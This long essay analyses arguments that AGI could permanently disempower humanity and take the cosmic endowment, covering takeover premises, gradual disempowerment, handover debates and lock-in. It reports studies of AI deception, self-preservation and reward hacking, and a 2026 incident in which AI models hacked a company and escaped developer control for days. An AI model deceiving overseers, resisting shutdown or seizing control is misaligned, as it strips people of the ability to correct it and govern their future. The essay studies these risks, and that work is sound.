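Thorstad thinks that neither result supports the fear of catastrophe. Engineers do not pick an AI's goals at random, so counting the possible goals is little guide to the ones AIs will have. Keeping options open also falls far short of seizing power over humanity. In the universe of bits, somebody has to set the weights, and if a designer gave the human region the highest weight, the AI would move resources into it. He also objects that the AIs in these models are wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to recognise a moral reason against it. He says that choosing the right goals may be hard, but that this needs a separate argument, because the theorems don't show it.

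One of Thorstad's proposed safeguards is to have the AI estimate γ, the probability that humans would judge an act not to be a moral catastrophe, and multiply the act's value by γ. An act worth 1,000 units with a γ of 1% would then count for 10, less than a harmless act worth 50. This works for ordinary stakes, but if an AI valued stars in proportion to their number, a plan to take 10²² stars would still count as 10²⁰ after the same reduction and would outweigh any modest alternative. Thorstad also suggests having the AI ignore every act with a γ below some threshold. This would work however valuable the act, but it would depend on the AI estimating γ honestly and on people keeping the rule in place.

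His criticism is weaker against premise 2 than against arguments about takeover. Scruples can prevent a bank robbery because it has victims, but the distant galaxies have no known inhabitants. An AI that refused to harm anybody might still settle them, much as an honest person might pick blackberries on common land. Thorstad concedes that an AI indifferent to a region would strip it, which he calls plausible but not especially novel. This is nearly enough for premise 2. An AI needs some concern for the people on Earth to spare it, but to leave empty galaxies for humans to use later, it must also believe that humans have a claim on them.

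The theorems assume, but do not show, that AIs add up value without limit, so that a second galaxy is worth as much as the first. Thorstad points out that most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing and would not try it even if they could succeed. An AI might similarly be satisfied with one planet, or care only about a task that ends. If every AI were like this, premise 2 would be false.

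### Four test cases

For Nesov, whether a mind is a rival depends on whether it grew out of human civilisation and whether that civilisation would endorse it on reflection. The word "species" suggests instead that it depends on whether the mind is biological or silicon. The table applies Nesov's test to four kinds of mind.

| Case | Would it use large amounts of matter? | Does it belong to the future of humanity? | Is it a rival? |
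|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that shares human values | Yes, for human purposes | Perhaps, but it need not | No |
| Uploaded humans | Probably | Yes, unless they become alien to it | Not usually |
| AI descendants endorsed on reflection | Probably | Yes | No |
| Many AIs with differing aims | Some would | Some might | Some would be |

**An AGI that shares human values.** This would be a distinct population with aims of its own, but the aims would coincide with ours. It would collect galaxies for humanity, as the aligned household robot makes coffee for its owner. The harder question is what happens if it shares human values only in part. Suppose an AI gives human purposes a weight a and its other purposes a weight 1 − a, and let x be the fraction of the endowment that it devotes to humanity. If it values matter in proportion to quantity, it maximises

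ax + (1 − a)(1 − x),

and so gives humanity everything when a is above one half and nothing when a is below. If each further galaxy matters less to it than the last, it might instead maximise

a ln x + (1 − a) ln(1 − x),

which is greatest when x = a. An AI with a weight of 10% on human purposes would then leave humanity a tenth of the endowment, or 400 million of Nesov's 4 billion galaxies. Premise 2 therefore depends on how far an AI shares human values and also on whether its appetite for matter tapers off.

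Uploaded humans, people who run as software, would have the speed and ease of copying that Nesov lists among the advantages of AI. They could outnumber biological people within days and would need the same matter as AIs. To someone who thinks only biological humans count, they would be as much a rival species as any AGI. Nesov would count them as part of humanity's future because they began as members of human civilisation. The competition for matter would be the same on either view, but Nesov would see it as competition within humanity's future, like that among nations now. Uploads could lose this status if, for example, one person made a trillion copies of himself and edited them until they cared about nothing that people now recognise as worthwhile. Their human origin would not be enough, since the rest of civilisation would hardly endorse them.

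**AI descendants.** Humans might one day create minds that were never human and regard them as heirs. Aguirre allows for this: people may eventually choose to build more sovereign AIs that resemble wise benefactors, provided that humanity makes the choice deliberately and understands how to do it safely. Such minds are not rivals on Nesov's definition, however much of the universe they use. (Whether a universe of AI successors would be good is a separate question, which belongs with premise 6.)

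Premise 2 depends on a question of fact, which is whether humanity would, on reflection, endorse the AIs that companies are about to build. It can look circular because, under Nesov's definition, an AI with that endorsement cannot be a rival. The definition also requires a proper understanding, and an AI that was good at persuasion could win approval that people would have refused had they understood the AI. The answer also depends on when people judge, since a civilisation that had spent 1,000 years studying minds would be better placed to do so than one with a few months between product releases.

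**Many AIs with differing aims.** AIs may also not all be on one side, though calling them a species suggests they would be. Nesov expects factions among the first AGIs. AI Frontiers predicts that AIs' interests would diverge from one another as well as from ours, as the interests of independent groups nearly always do. Some AIs might then be humanity's allies against others. If AIs that shared human values held a tenth of the power and could defend it, they might secure a tenth of the endowment for human purposes.

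In Liron Shapira's podcast debate *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, he and Craig Kaplan, a developer of AI systems, argued about whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive next to a "Caesar" that wanted to conquer the universe. Kaplan puts his hopes in a large network of AIs that check one another's work faster than humans can think. Such a network might protect the unambitious AIs on Earth, but nobody lives in distant galaxies to defend them, so they go to whoever sends probes. AIs that are content with what they have will not send any. If 999 AIs out of 1,000 have modest wants and the last one wants everything, the last one gets the galaxies unless the others, or humans, stop it from launching.

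## How humans could lose control

Humans could stop such a launch only if they still had the power to forbid it, and according to premise 3 they would lose that power. AIs might seize it, people might hand it over deliberately, or AIs might gradually replace people until no important decision depended on humans. Seizure and gradual replacement need separate arguments, because someone who is sure AIs will never attack could still expect people to lose their influence.

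### What humanity would be losing

Writers who warn about losing control of AI seldom explain what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway. Most people want the sun to rise tomorrow, and it will, but humanity does not control the sunrise. For humanity, control is the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. A civilisation that could never revise its goals would not be in control in this sense, even if it achieved all the goals it had originally set.

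Control over the future differs from control over particular AIs. People could lose control of their future without any AI gaining it, for example if a flood of fake AI-generated evidence made the courts useless. They might also be unable to command an AI and still get what they wanted from the world. Premise 3 is about control over the future, so an AI that escapes from its developers matters here only if the escape leads to people losing that control.

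One objection is that humanity never had such control and so cannot lose it. Nobody governs the world, and humanity never collectively chose to have an industrial revolution. Chin and colleagues accept much of this. They describe humanity as having no defined centre of authority and no explicit objectives, only goals that emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. But they also give an example of humanity acting as a whole. After scientists noticed that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer began to recover. Humanity has dealt less well with climate change. Human control over the future is weak and uneven, but people would still lose something if AI took it from them.

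The objection does make the loss smaller. If humanity would otherwise have ended up with a future that nobody chose and few would endorse, it loses less to AGI than a civilisation that guided its future well would.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means AIs have illegitimate power over what people do. A basketball coach has power over the players, but does not dominate them if they consent to it for their own good. Incapacitation means people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or build good lives. Disenfranchisement means humans no longer influence how civilisation develops. People living on Nesov's small share would be disenfranchised, but they might be better able to build good lives than anyone is today. Premise 3 requires only disenfranchisement. On Bales's definition, humanity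 keeps some influence even if one human dictator makes all the decisions, so a dictatorship that AI made possible would not make premise 3 true.

### Takeover

AIs could begin a takeover with power that people had given them for ordinary reasons. In Bales's account, AI tools help researchers build better AI, and profits from AI pay for more research. AIs might then surpass people in many fields, outnumber them, and run much of the economy and the armed forces. If many of these AIs had goals that more power would help them achieve, and they could coordinate, they might be able to take the rest of the power. But Bales guesses that AIs will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

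Dung is bolder. He argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, from four main premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI, it will.
3. If it builds such AI, some of that AI will be misaligned.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.

He adds that the attempt will succeed, but this almost follows from how he defines capability. He calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if an attempt would succeed.

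Dung thinks AIs would only need to surpass humans in a few fields that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy or scientific research, to satisfy his first premise. They would not need to be superintelligent, because humans came to dominate other mammals through cognitive advantages. He wrote when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, and he relied on a projection that the computing power available to train the largest models would grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. Christiano's forecast of billions of superhuman AIs within four years is far more aggressive than this premise requires.

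Dung defends the second premise by pointing to incentives and the difficulty of getting rivals to abstain together. For the third, he argues that alignment is a hard technical problem and that many developers will attempt it. Even if each of 20 developers independently had a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would fail would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

However, a failure would matter only if the misaligned AI were also capable, which in Dung's sense depends on the opposition it faces. An AI that could have overpowered the world of 2024 might have no chance in a world where thousands of equally able AIs guarded the power stations and laboratories. One careless developer is therefore not enough to make the third premise true, because the misaligned AI must also be stronger than everything people and their own AIs can set against it.

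The fourth premise is the weakest. Dung supports it by arguing that disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of misaligned goals. But an agent may decline to do something useful because it also cares about other things, as Thorstad's bank robbery example illustrates. The AI may have modest aims, or aims it can achieve more easily by making a deal with people than by fighting them.

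A simple model from the economics of war shows when a deal is possible. Suppose AIs believe they would win a war with probability p, humans believe they would win with probability q, and the war would cost each side a fraction c of whatever they are fighting over. The AIs will refuse any share smaller than p − c, and humans will refuse any share smaller than q − c. A division that satisfies both exists only if

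p + q − 2c ≤ 1.

If humans and AIs agree about each side's odds of winning a war, there is always a deal that both prefer to fighting. But if the AIs are 95% sure of winning and humans rate their own chances at 40%, they will fight unless the war would cost each side at least 17.5% of what is at stake. Since nobody has seen a war of this kind, the two sides could easily misjudge each other. They would also need some way to make the deal last, because AIs that kept growing stronger would soon have reason to reopen it.

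Even peace might not leave humans in control. If both sides agreed that the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, humans could expect to bargain for about 5% of the total, give or take the losses avoided by not fighting. On Nesov's total, that is still 200 million galaxies. But if the AIs later became certain of victory, humans' only remaining leverage would be the losses a fight would cause. Doubts about the fourth premise are therefore good reasons to doubt that AIs will attack, but weaker reasons to think that humans will stay in control.

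Since Dung's conclusion follows from his premises, it is at least as probable as all of them being true. Suppose someone gives each of the first three premises an 80% chance and the fourth 30%, in each case assuming the earlier ones are true. They should then put the probability of disempowerment by 2100 at no less than about 15% (0.8³ × 0.3). However, Bales finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AIs to gain extreme amounts of power. AIs that emptied bank accounts and shut down electricity grids would ruin many lives, but parliaments and generals could still make decisions. To disenfranchise humanity, AIs would have to deprive every government, company and popular movement of its influence.

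### Gradual disempowerment

People might also give up that influence without resisting. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity could lose control through a slow accumulation of small delegations, many of them reasonable to the people who make them, as well as through a single failure. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this gradual process gradual disempowerment. On their account, it would require only steady improvement in AI, and no AI would need to seek power or conspire with others.

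The argument is that institutions serve people fairly well largely because they need people in order to run. Companies need workers, so they pay wages, and since workers spend those wages, companies make things people want. If AIs did every job better and more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that did not. Much of the economy could then consist of AI-run companies selling chips and electricity to one another.

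Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to keep the population healthy and educated. They need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd. They need some consent, because strikes and revolts can bring a country to a halt. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and often allow them less say. A government that taxed AI companies and employed AI police would need its citizens even less.

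Culture might change in the same way. People have always written the songs, sermons and newspapers that shape what other people want. If AIs produced most of these and provided much of people's companionship, the ideas that spread might encourage people to leave more decisions to AIs. Each change would make the others harder to resist. People with no economic power would struggle to win political protection for their incomes, and might not ask for it if they got their opinions from AIs.

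Humans could end up directing only a small share of the world's wealth without anyone taking any from them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that humans direct 90% of the world's wealth and AIs direct 10%. Human-directed wealth grows by 20% a year and AI-directed wealth by 30%, because the AIs make decisions faster. After 50 years, humans as a group would be about 9,000 times richer, but they would direct only 14% of the total. After 100 years, they would direct 0.3%, even though their lives might have improved every year.

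The example depends on AI-directed wealth growing faster than human wealth, and critics see no reason it should. If AIs serve their owners faithfully, an owner can have one invest as well as any other AI could, and human wealth will keep pace. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest version of this criticism. It agrees that most people might lose power, but finds little argument in the original paper that all humans would, unless AIs are misaligned. A few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. If developers have solved alignment, those people will have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them if they are heading for disaster. It is hard to see why they would compete, or let the culture drift, until they had lost everything themselves.

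Defenders of the argument reply that a warning does not help people coordinate. Governments have had detailed warnings about climate change for decades, and each still has reasons to let others bear the cost of acting on them. Even when everyone would gain from stopping a race, they may not agree on how to divide the gain. Some leaders may also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and AIs take over afterwards.

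Another reply is that AIs might be loyal to an institution, such as a company or a state, and not to the person at the top of it. The nominal head could end up like the British monarch, who has hardly any say in how the government spends the taxes it collects in his name. But British kings lost their powers through conflict. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and the people who gained power as a result had wanted it and were prepared to fight for it. This history suggests that AIs would also have to threaten force, which would be closer to a takeover than to a gradual loss of human control.

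The critics have the stronger argument as long as AIs are properly aligned. A slow decline would then probably leave a few humans in charge, and most people would have lost their power to other people rather than to AIs. But "aligned" has to mean more than obedient or loyal here. An assistant that only follows instructions will not warn its owner, unless asked, that the owner's whole industry is heading for ruin. An AI that is loyal to a company might spread the company's factories across the galaxies without any human ever having wanted that. Nesov would not count such a future as humanity's unless humanity would endorse it on reflection.

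If AIs are not properly aligned, gradually delegating control to them makes a takeover easier. AIs that already run factories, banks and the army would have much less left to seize, and they could wait until people had delegated the rest.

However, people can delegate to AIs without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost both its influence over the long-run course of civilisation and every realistic way of restoring it. People who delegate may still hold the right to decide, have something to replace the AIs with, and belong to institutions that can change the arrangement. All three would have to fail for humanity to be permanently disempowered, and heavy reliance on AI does not show that they will.

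### The evidence so far

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, and they focus on systems that seek power. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would carry over to the real world. They settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study was inadequate on any of these points, they classed its evidence as speculative. Otherwise they rated the property weakly or highly plausible or implausible, depending on the study's quality and findings.

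| Property | What an AI with it would do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Pursue complex goals on its own across many tasks | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursue an unintended goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Change people's beliefs or behaviour | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Earn a high score without doing the intended work | Weakly plausible |
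| Self-preservation | Resist shutdown or replacement | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Mislead people in order to reach a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copy itself without human help | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Understand what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

Deception had the broadest support, from seven assessments. Several of these found models pretending to share their trainers' aims or scheming against instructions, but the researchers could not rule out that the models were imitating patterns suggested by artificial prompts. The two studies of replication gave conflicting evidence. A more generous scoring standard could have changed the verdict on situational awareness to "weakly plausible".

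"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues think it may be impossible to responsibly get better evidence about the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape would have to give it a real chance of escaping. The studies covered models only up to mid-2025, so the review reveals little about newer ones. Because the researchers chose studies partly for their influence, striking results are probably over-represented, which makes the modest verdicts more significant.

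The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is more recent than any of the models in these studies. No researcher had written a prompt to tempt OpenAI's models into hacking a real company, so the incident lacks some of the artificiality that weakens the laboratory evidence. But it is a single episode that began inside an unusual test, so we can't infer from it how often AIs would behave like this in ordinary work.

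Uuk and colleagues describe other researchers' scale, which grades a loss of control by the harm it does and how hard it is to stop. A deviation does little harm and is easy to stop. A bounded loss of control is severe but possible to stop, and a strict loss of control is severe and very hard to stop. The July incident was somewhere between a deviation and a bounded loss. People found out about it, and they could still shut the models down.

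To threaten humanity's control of the future, the AIs would have needed to want lasting power and to hide their plans from investigators for much longer than a week. They would also have needed to keep their computers running without human suppliers and to withstand every government and AI that opposed them. The incident doesn't show that they could do any of this, but it does show that a developer can lose control of its own systems for days, which is how a more serious attempt might begin.

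None of this bears much on gradual disempowerment, which Uuk and colleagues leave out of their review. The best evidence on it comes from ordinary business. Chin and colleagues describe how Klarna, a payments company, reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The company slowed its hiring, service got worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to hire people again. He could still reverse the decision because there were people to hire.

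People may not always be able to take back work they have handed to AI. Chin and colleagues also cite experiments in which people practised problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it. In a test on fractions, these people solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. This result is a reason to worry, though a short experiment cannot show what happens to a profession over decades.

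Human oversight can also fail even when a formal approval process is in place. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea ran a promotion on the anniversary of a massacre, with a slogan that many people read as mocking the country's democracy movement. The company said a generative AI tool had produced the wording. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and according to Chin and colleagues, some signed off without opening the attachments.

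These failures are small and far from a civilisation that nobody can control, and people noticed them because customers complained. If the argument for gradual disempowerment is right, such failures will become more important and harder to reverse, but the evidence does not yet show that trend.

### Staying in charge of more capable AIs

People often control agents who are more capable than they are. Patients who cannot operate on themselves can still refuse surgery or ask for another opinion, and shareholders who could not run a company can dismiss its managers. They have this control because they hold the right to decide, can find a replacement, and have courts to enforce their decisions. Humans could remain in control of AIs in much the same way, provided that the AIs stopped working when dismissed.

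Speed makes this harder. Control requires enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety. A committee that meets once a month lacks the capacity to oversee AIs that think fifty times as fast as its members. Humans would therefore need AIs on their side, and good reason to trust at least some of them.

One proposal is to have AIs that people trust check the next, slightly more capable generation, which then checks the one after it. This is promising because checking work is often easier than producing it. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof she could never have found. But an AI's motives are harder to check than a proof, and errors accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on its loyalty intact, that loyalty would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. The odds would be better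 if people could stop after any generation and repair a mistake before going on.

Chin and colleagues recommend giving AIs more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and taking it back when the AIs do worse than whatever they replaced. They would keep AIs in an advisory role when people set the highest goals. They also suggest imposing heavier obligations on AI companies as society depends on them more, as regulators already do with the largest banks. These measures would work against the slow route only if competitors adopted them too, since a careful company could lose its market to less careful rivals.

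Humans could stay in control without keeping up with AIs at everything. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap between what AIs can do and what people can do to monitor and restrain them does not by itself mean that people have lost control, because existing safeguards may still be more than strong enough. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. Humanity could let AIs run every factory and hospital and still decide what becomes of the galaxies, if it kept an effective veto over who leaves the solar system. But one launch that nobody was watching for could lose humanity the galaxies even if it kept all its parliaments, since a single self-copying probe would need only a tiny part of the power in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan and could build others when it arrived.

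## Whether the loss would be chosen, and whether it could be undone

Nesov says that humanity is giving the cosmic endowment away, but people can lose something preventable without giving it. A night watchman who lets thieves empty a museum could have stopped them, yet he has not donated the paintings. A transfer is fully voluntary only if it meets four conditions:

1. The giver knows what it is giving.
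2. The giver has the right to give it.
3. The giver could refuse.
4. No rival's choice forces the giver's hand.

Someone who can refuse to give something away may still be under pressure from rivals. A farmer can refuse to sell his field, but if his neighbours sell theirs and that allows a dam to flood the whole valley, he loses his field anyway.

### Who would be giving

Developers know better than anyone what they are risking. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. RedState's *The Chilling Threat for Humanity Quietly Spreading Inside Silicon Valley's AI Labs* (2026) reproduces a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more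 than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Both men were writing about extinction. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation closer to Nesov's subject. An unnamed employee of a large AI company told Ruxandra Teslo that he expected a superintelligence to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He did not prefer this, but he thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence and that humanity had nowhere else to go once it existed. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, found such views common there.

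Developers own their models but not the cosmic endowment, so they have no right to give it away. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), the campaigner Tristan Harris complains that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent.

Companies can choose to stop developing more capable models, at least for a while. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and says in *People must remain in control of the future* that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But by early December it was using a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *AI #197*.

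Rivalry is the usual excuse for going on. Alberto Romero, in *The Singularity Paradox*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which people founded each leading AI company to stop another from winning. Suppose two companies must each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A company that pauses while the other races gets 0. If the lone racer gets 5, this is a true prisoner's dilemma, because racing pays better whatever the other company does. If the lone racer gets only 3, a company does better to pause when it thinks the other will pause with a high enough probability q:

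4q ≥ 3q + 2(1 − q), so q ≥ 2/3.

What a developer gains by racing while others pause depends on whether it would control the AGI it built. If premise 3 is correct and AGI takes control from its makers, winning the race is worth less than a shared pause. A developer that accepts Nesov's argument therefore can't justify racing as a prisoner's dilemma, unless its owners care mainly about profits in the years before they lose control. Its only other justification is that it doesn't trust its rivals to pause. If each of five rivals is 90% likely to keep to a pause, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is too low to justify pausing. At 95% each, the chance is 77%, which is high enough. OpenAI complains of this lack of assurance, saying that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

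Governments have more power to refuse than any company, since they can ban training runs or close data centres, but they may not know enough to use that power. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to receive reports on how much of AI development has been automated. Governments also have no right to give the endowment away. They can make commitments only on behalf of their own citizens, who can later elect someone to reverse them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids states from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, so no state has legal ownership to transfer.

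Governments face rivals too. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), the view that companies, their employees and whole countries should stop even if others continue. He supports a global pause, but fears that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will build superintelligence. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. If Alexander is right, a careful company that continues is acting under duress. But it also adds to the pressure on the others, so duress is a weaker excuse for the companies as a group than for any one of them.

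The public has never voted on whether to build AGI, and buying AI products does not amount to agreeing to give away humanity's cosmic future. People could refuse through their governments if enough of them knew what was at stake and cared.

Future generations have the most to lose, and we cannot ask them. If people alive now hold the endowment in trust for their descendants, they may use some of it but have no right to give the rest away. Someone who thinks people who do not yet exist have no claims on us would reject the comparison to a trust.

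| Party | Knows what it is giving? | Has the right to give it? | Could refuse? | Free of rivals' pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Partly | No | Yes, for a time | No |
| Governments | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| The public | Mostly not | Perhaps, if all agreed | Only through governments | No |
| Future generations | No | Perhaps, for their own part | No | They have no say |

No party meets all four conditions, so humanity would not be giving the endowment away in the full sense. Particular people would still choose every step, such as when an engineer stays in her job, a board approves a training run, or a minister drops a bill. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, warned in his lecture *The Silent Consensus* that wise decisions at each step could still lead to an outcome nobody favours. OpenAI published the lecture as his own view.

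Nesov's case for waiting requires only that people could prevent the loss if enough of them acted together. His accusation that humanity is squandering its inheritance also assumes that humanity as a whole is making the choice. It would be more accurate to say that a few people are risking something that belongs to everyone, and that others who could stop them are not doing so.

### The dispute over handover

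In late 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone intended a handover, a deliberate transfer of control over society to AI. In his lecture at Harvard in October, Ball had described how gradual disempowerment might begin in a single company, whose owners give up control because human managers only slow its AIs down. He thinks many people in the industry silently accept that human primacy will end this way.

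Alexander openly defends one version of handover. Teslo quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. She asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and what part most people's consent would play.

Humanity would not necessarily lose the endowment under Alexander's proposal. By Nesov's definition of humanity's future, a handover to a truly aligned AI could leave humanity with most of the galaxies, though people would no longer govern. If the AI only seemed aligned, humanity could lose nearly all of them. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would object even if the AI were perfect.

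Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a "handover" in a post on 22 November. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and work only on making it safe. He also found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of something a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him as adding the next day that "this path is not inevitable". He also said that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than to self-improving AI.

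On 30 November OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This was a change of emphasis for its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said in February that he wanted eventually to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI (Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*). Handing over one company is much less than handing over society, but in Ball's account a handover of society begins that way.

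Axios reported that rival executives were criticising a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give superintelligent AI some power to decide. Dario Amodei, who heads the company, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions for thousands of years. People should not trade legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, he argued, and this objection applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished this from letting AI design a drug or write a program, which he often favours. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the reply, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

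Amodei's distinction is sound, but it may not hold in practice. Ball's company automates one task after another until nobody in it decides anything important, without ever handing over any government.

Mowshowitz accepts that most of the companies' leaders do not want a handover, but he thinks they have no better plan for what to do after building superintelligence. He cites the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who proposes having AIs monitor other AIs and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. This plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that is no worse than a handover.

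The denials are therefore good evidence that few executives will publicly defend giving up control, but much weaker evidence that their companies will keep it.

### Whether competition makes the loss inevitable

Teslo's source thought the matter was already settled. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, defended this view more generally in its 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. The essay argues that technologies tend to appear soon after their prerequisites, that several inventors often reach them independently, and that societies that reject a very useful technology fall behind those that adopt it. It concludes that people can hasten or delay full automation but not prevent it. Philosophers call this kind of view technological determinism.

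In Programmable Mutter's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, the political scientist Henry Farrell objects that much writing about AI assumes a particular future and interprets the present in light of it, although nobody can know how AI will develop.

Independent invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal achieves little. If Alexander Graham Bell had given up the telephone, Elisha Gray would have had one very soon. But independent invention is weaker evidence that a refusal by everyone able to build a technology would fail. Governments agreed to ban CFCs, though that was easier because industry had substitutes, and nothing else offers what AGI does. Determinism also leaves open when AGI arrives, which is what Nesov's argument is mainly about. Even if AGI is inevitable, people still have the choice he cares about if it could arrive in 1,000 years instead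 of 10.

Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. In the two-company game, if each company is sure the other will race, both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred to pause and get 4 each. Teslo told the *New York Times* that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them, because they feel unable to stop on their own. This is a coordination problem, and governments exist partly to solve such problems.

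### How an arrangement could last for millions of years

Past regimes have all been temporary because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and soldiers change sides. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes of change. They think AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and institutions that competently pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

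Their argument begins with digital error correction. Suppose an institution keeps seven copies of a file that records its values. Each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and once a year a program compares the copies and restores every bit to the majority's version. An error survives only if the same bit flips in at least four copies in the same year. The chance of this is about

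35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻²³,

since there are 35 ways to choose four copies out of seven. A file of a trillion bits would suffer one lasting error about every 29 billion years. Two more copies would stretch this to about 8 million billion years.

The meaning of a text can change even when its wording is perfectly preserved, as has happened with old constitutions. An institution could instead preserve a mind, either an AI or a detailed emulation of a human brain, and ask it to settle hard cases. The institution could restart the mind from the same saved state each time, so that its views did not change over the centuries. Copies of the mind could also do the institution's work, replacing soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse orders.

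The arrangement also needs a monopoly of force. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military power backs the institution when it begins, so that nobody on Earth could overthrow it. Even a regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has only a 50% chance of lasting 69 years. To have the same chance of lasting a million years, it must keep the yearly risk below about 1 in 1.4 million.

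Several of these assumptions are open to doubt. The calculation about copying holds only if errors are independent, but a hacker or a software fault could change every copy at once. A mind restarted from an old state might not understand the world it had to judge, and teaching it about that world could change its values. Competing AIs might never agree to create a single dominant institution, and aliens could attack. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such stability would be feasible, but that does not show it is likely.

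Holden Karnofsky argues that this century could shape the very long-run future, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

However, permanent disempowerment requires much less than this. *What is lock-in* compares several definitions. Riedel's requires a singleton (a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level) whose values never change. On a broader definition, any property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Human exclusion from power could meet that definition without a singleton. AIs might quarrel for a billion years, and their values might change beyond recognition, without any faction ever returning control to humans.

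Doubts about whether the AIs' values would stay stable therefore give little reason to expect humans to recover control. Nesov's forecast that humans will keep a small share is more vulnerable to these doubts, because it depends on the AIs caring about humanity indefinitely.

### Whether people could take it back

People who had lost their economic and military leverage could take back control by force only if some of the AIs joined them. The AIs could also choose to return power, and people might try to get them to promise this before handing anything over, for example by granting AIs authority for ten years at a time and requiring a popular vote to renew it.

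A temporary handover of power would be hard to enforce. A misaligned AI could keep its promise for as long as people were able to punish it, then ignore the expiry date. An aligned AI could keep its promise permanently, and lock-in technology might help, since error correction can preserve a duty to return power as well as any other value. A revocable handover is therefore safest with an AI that people already have good reason to trust, and it offers the least protection against a misaligned one.

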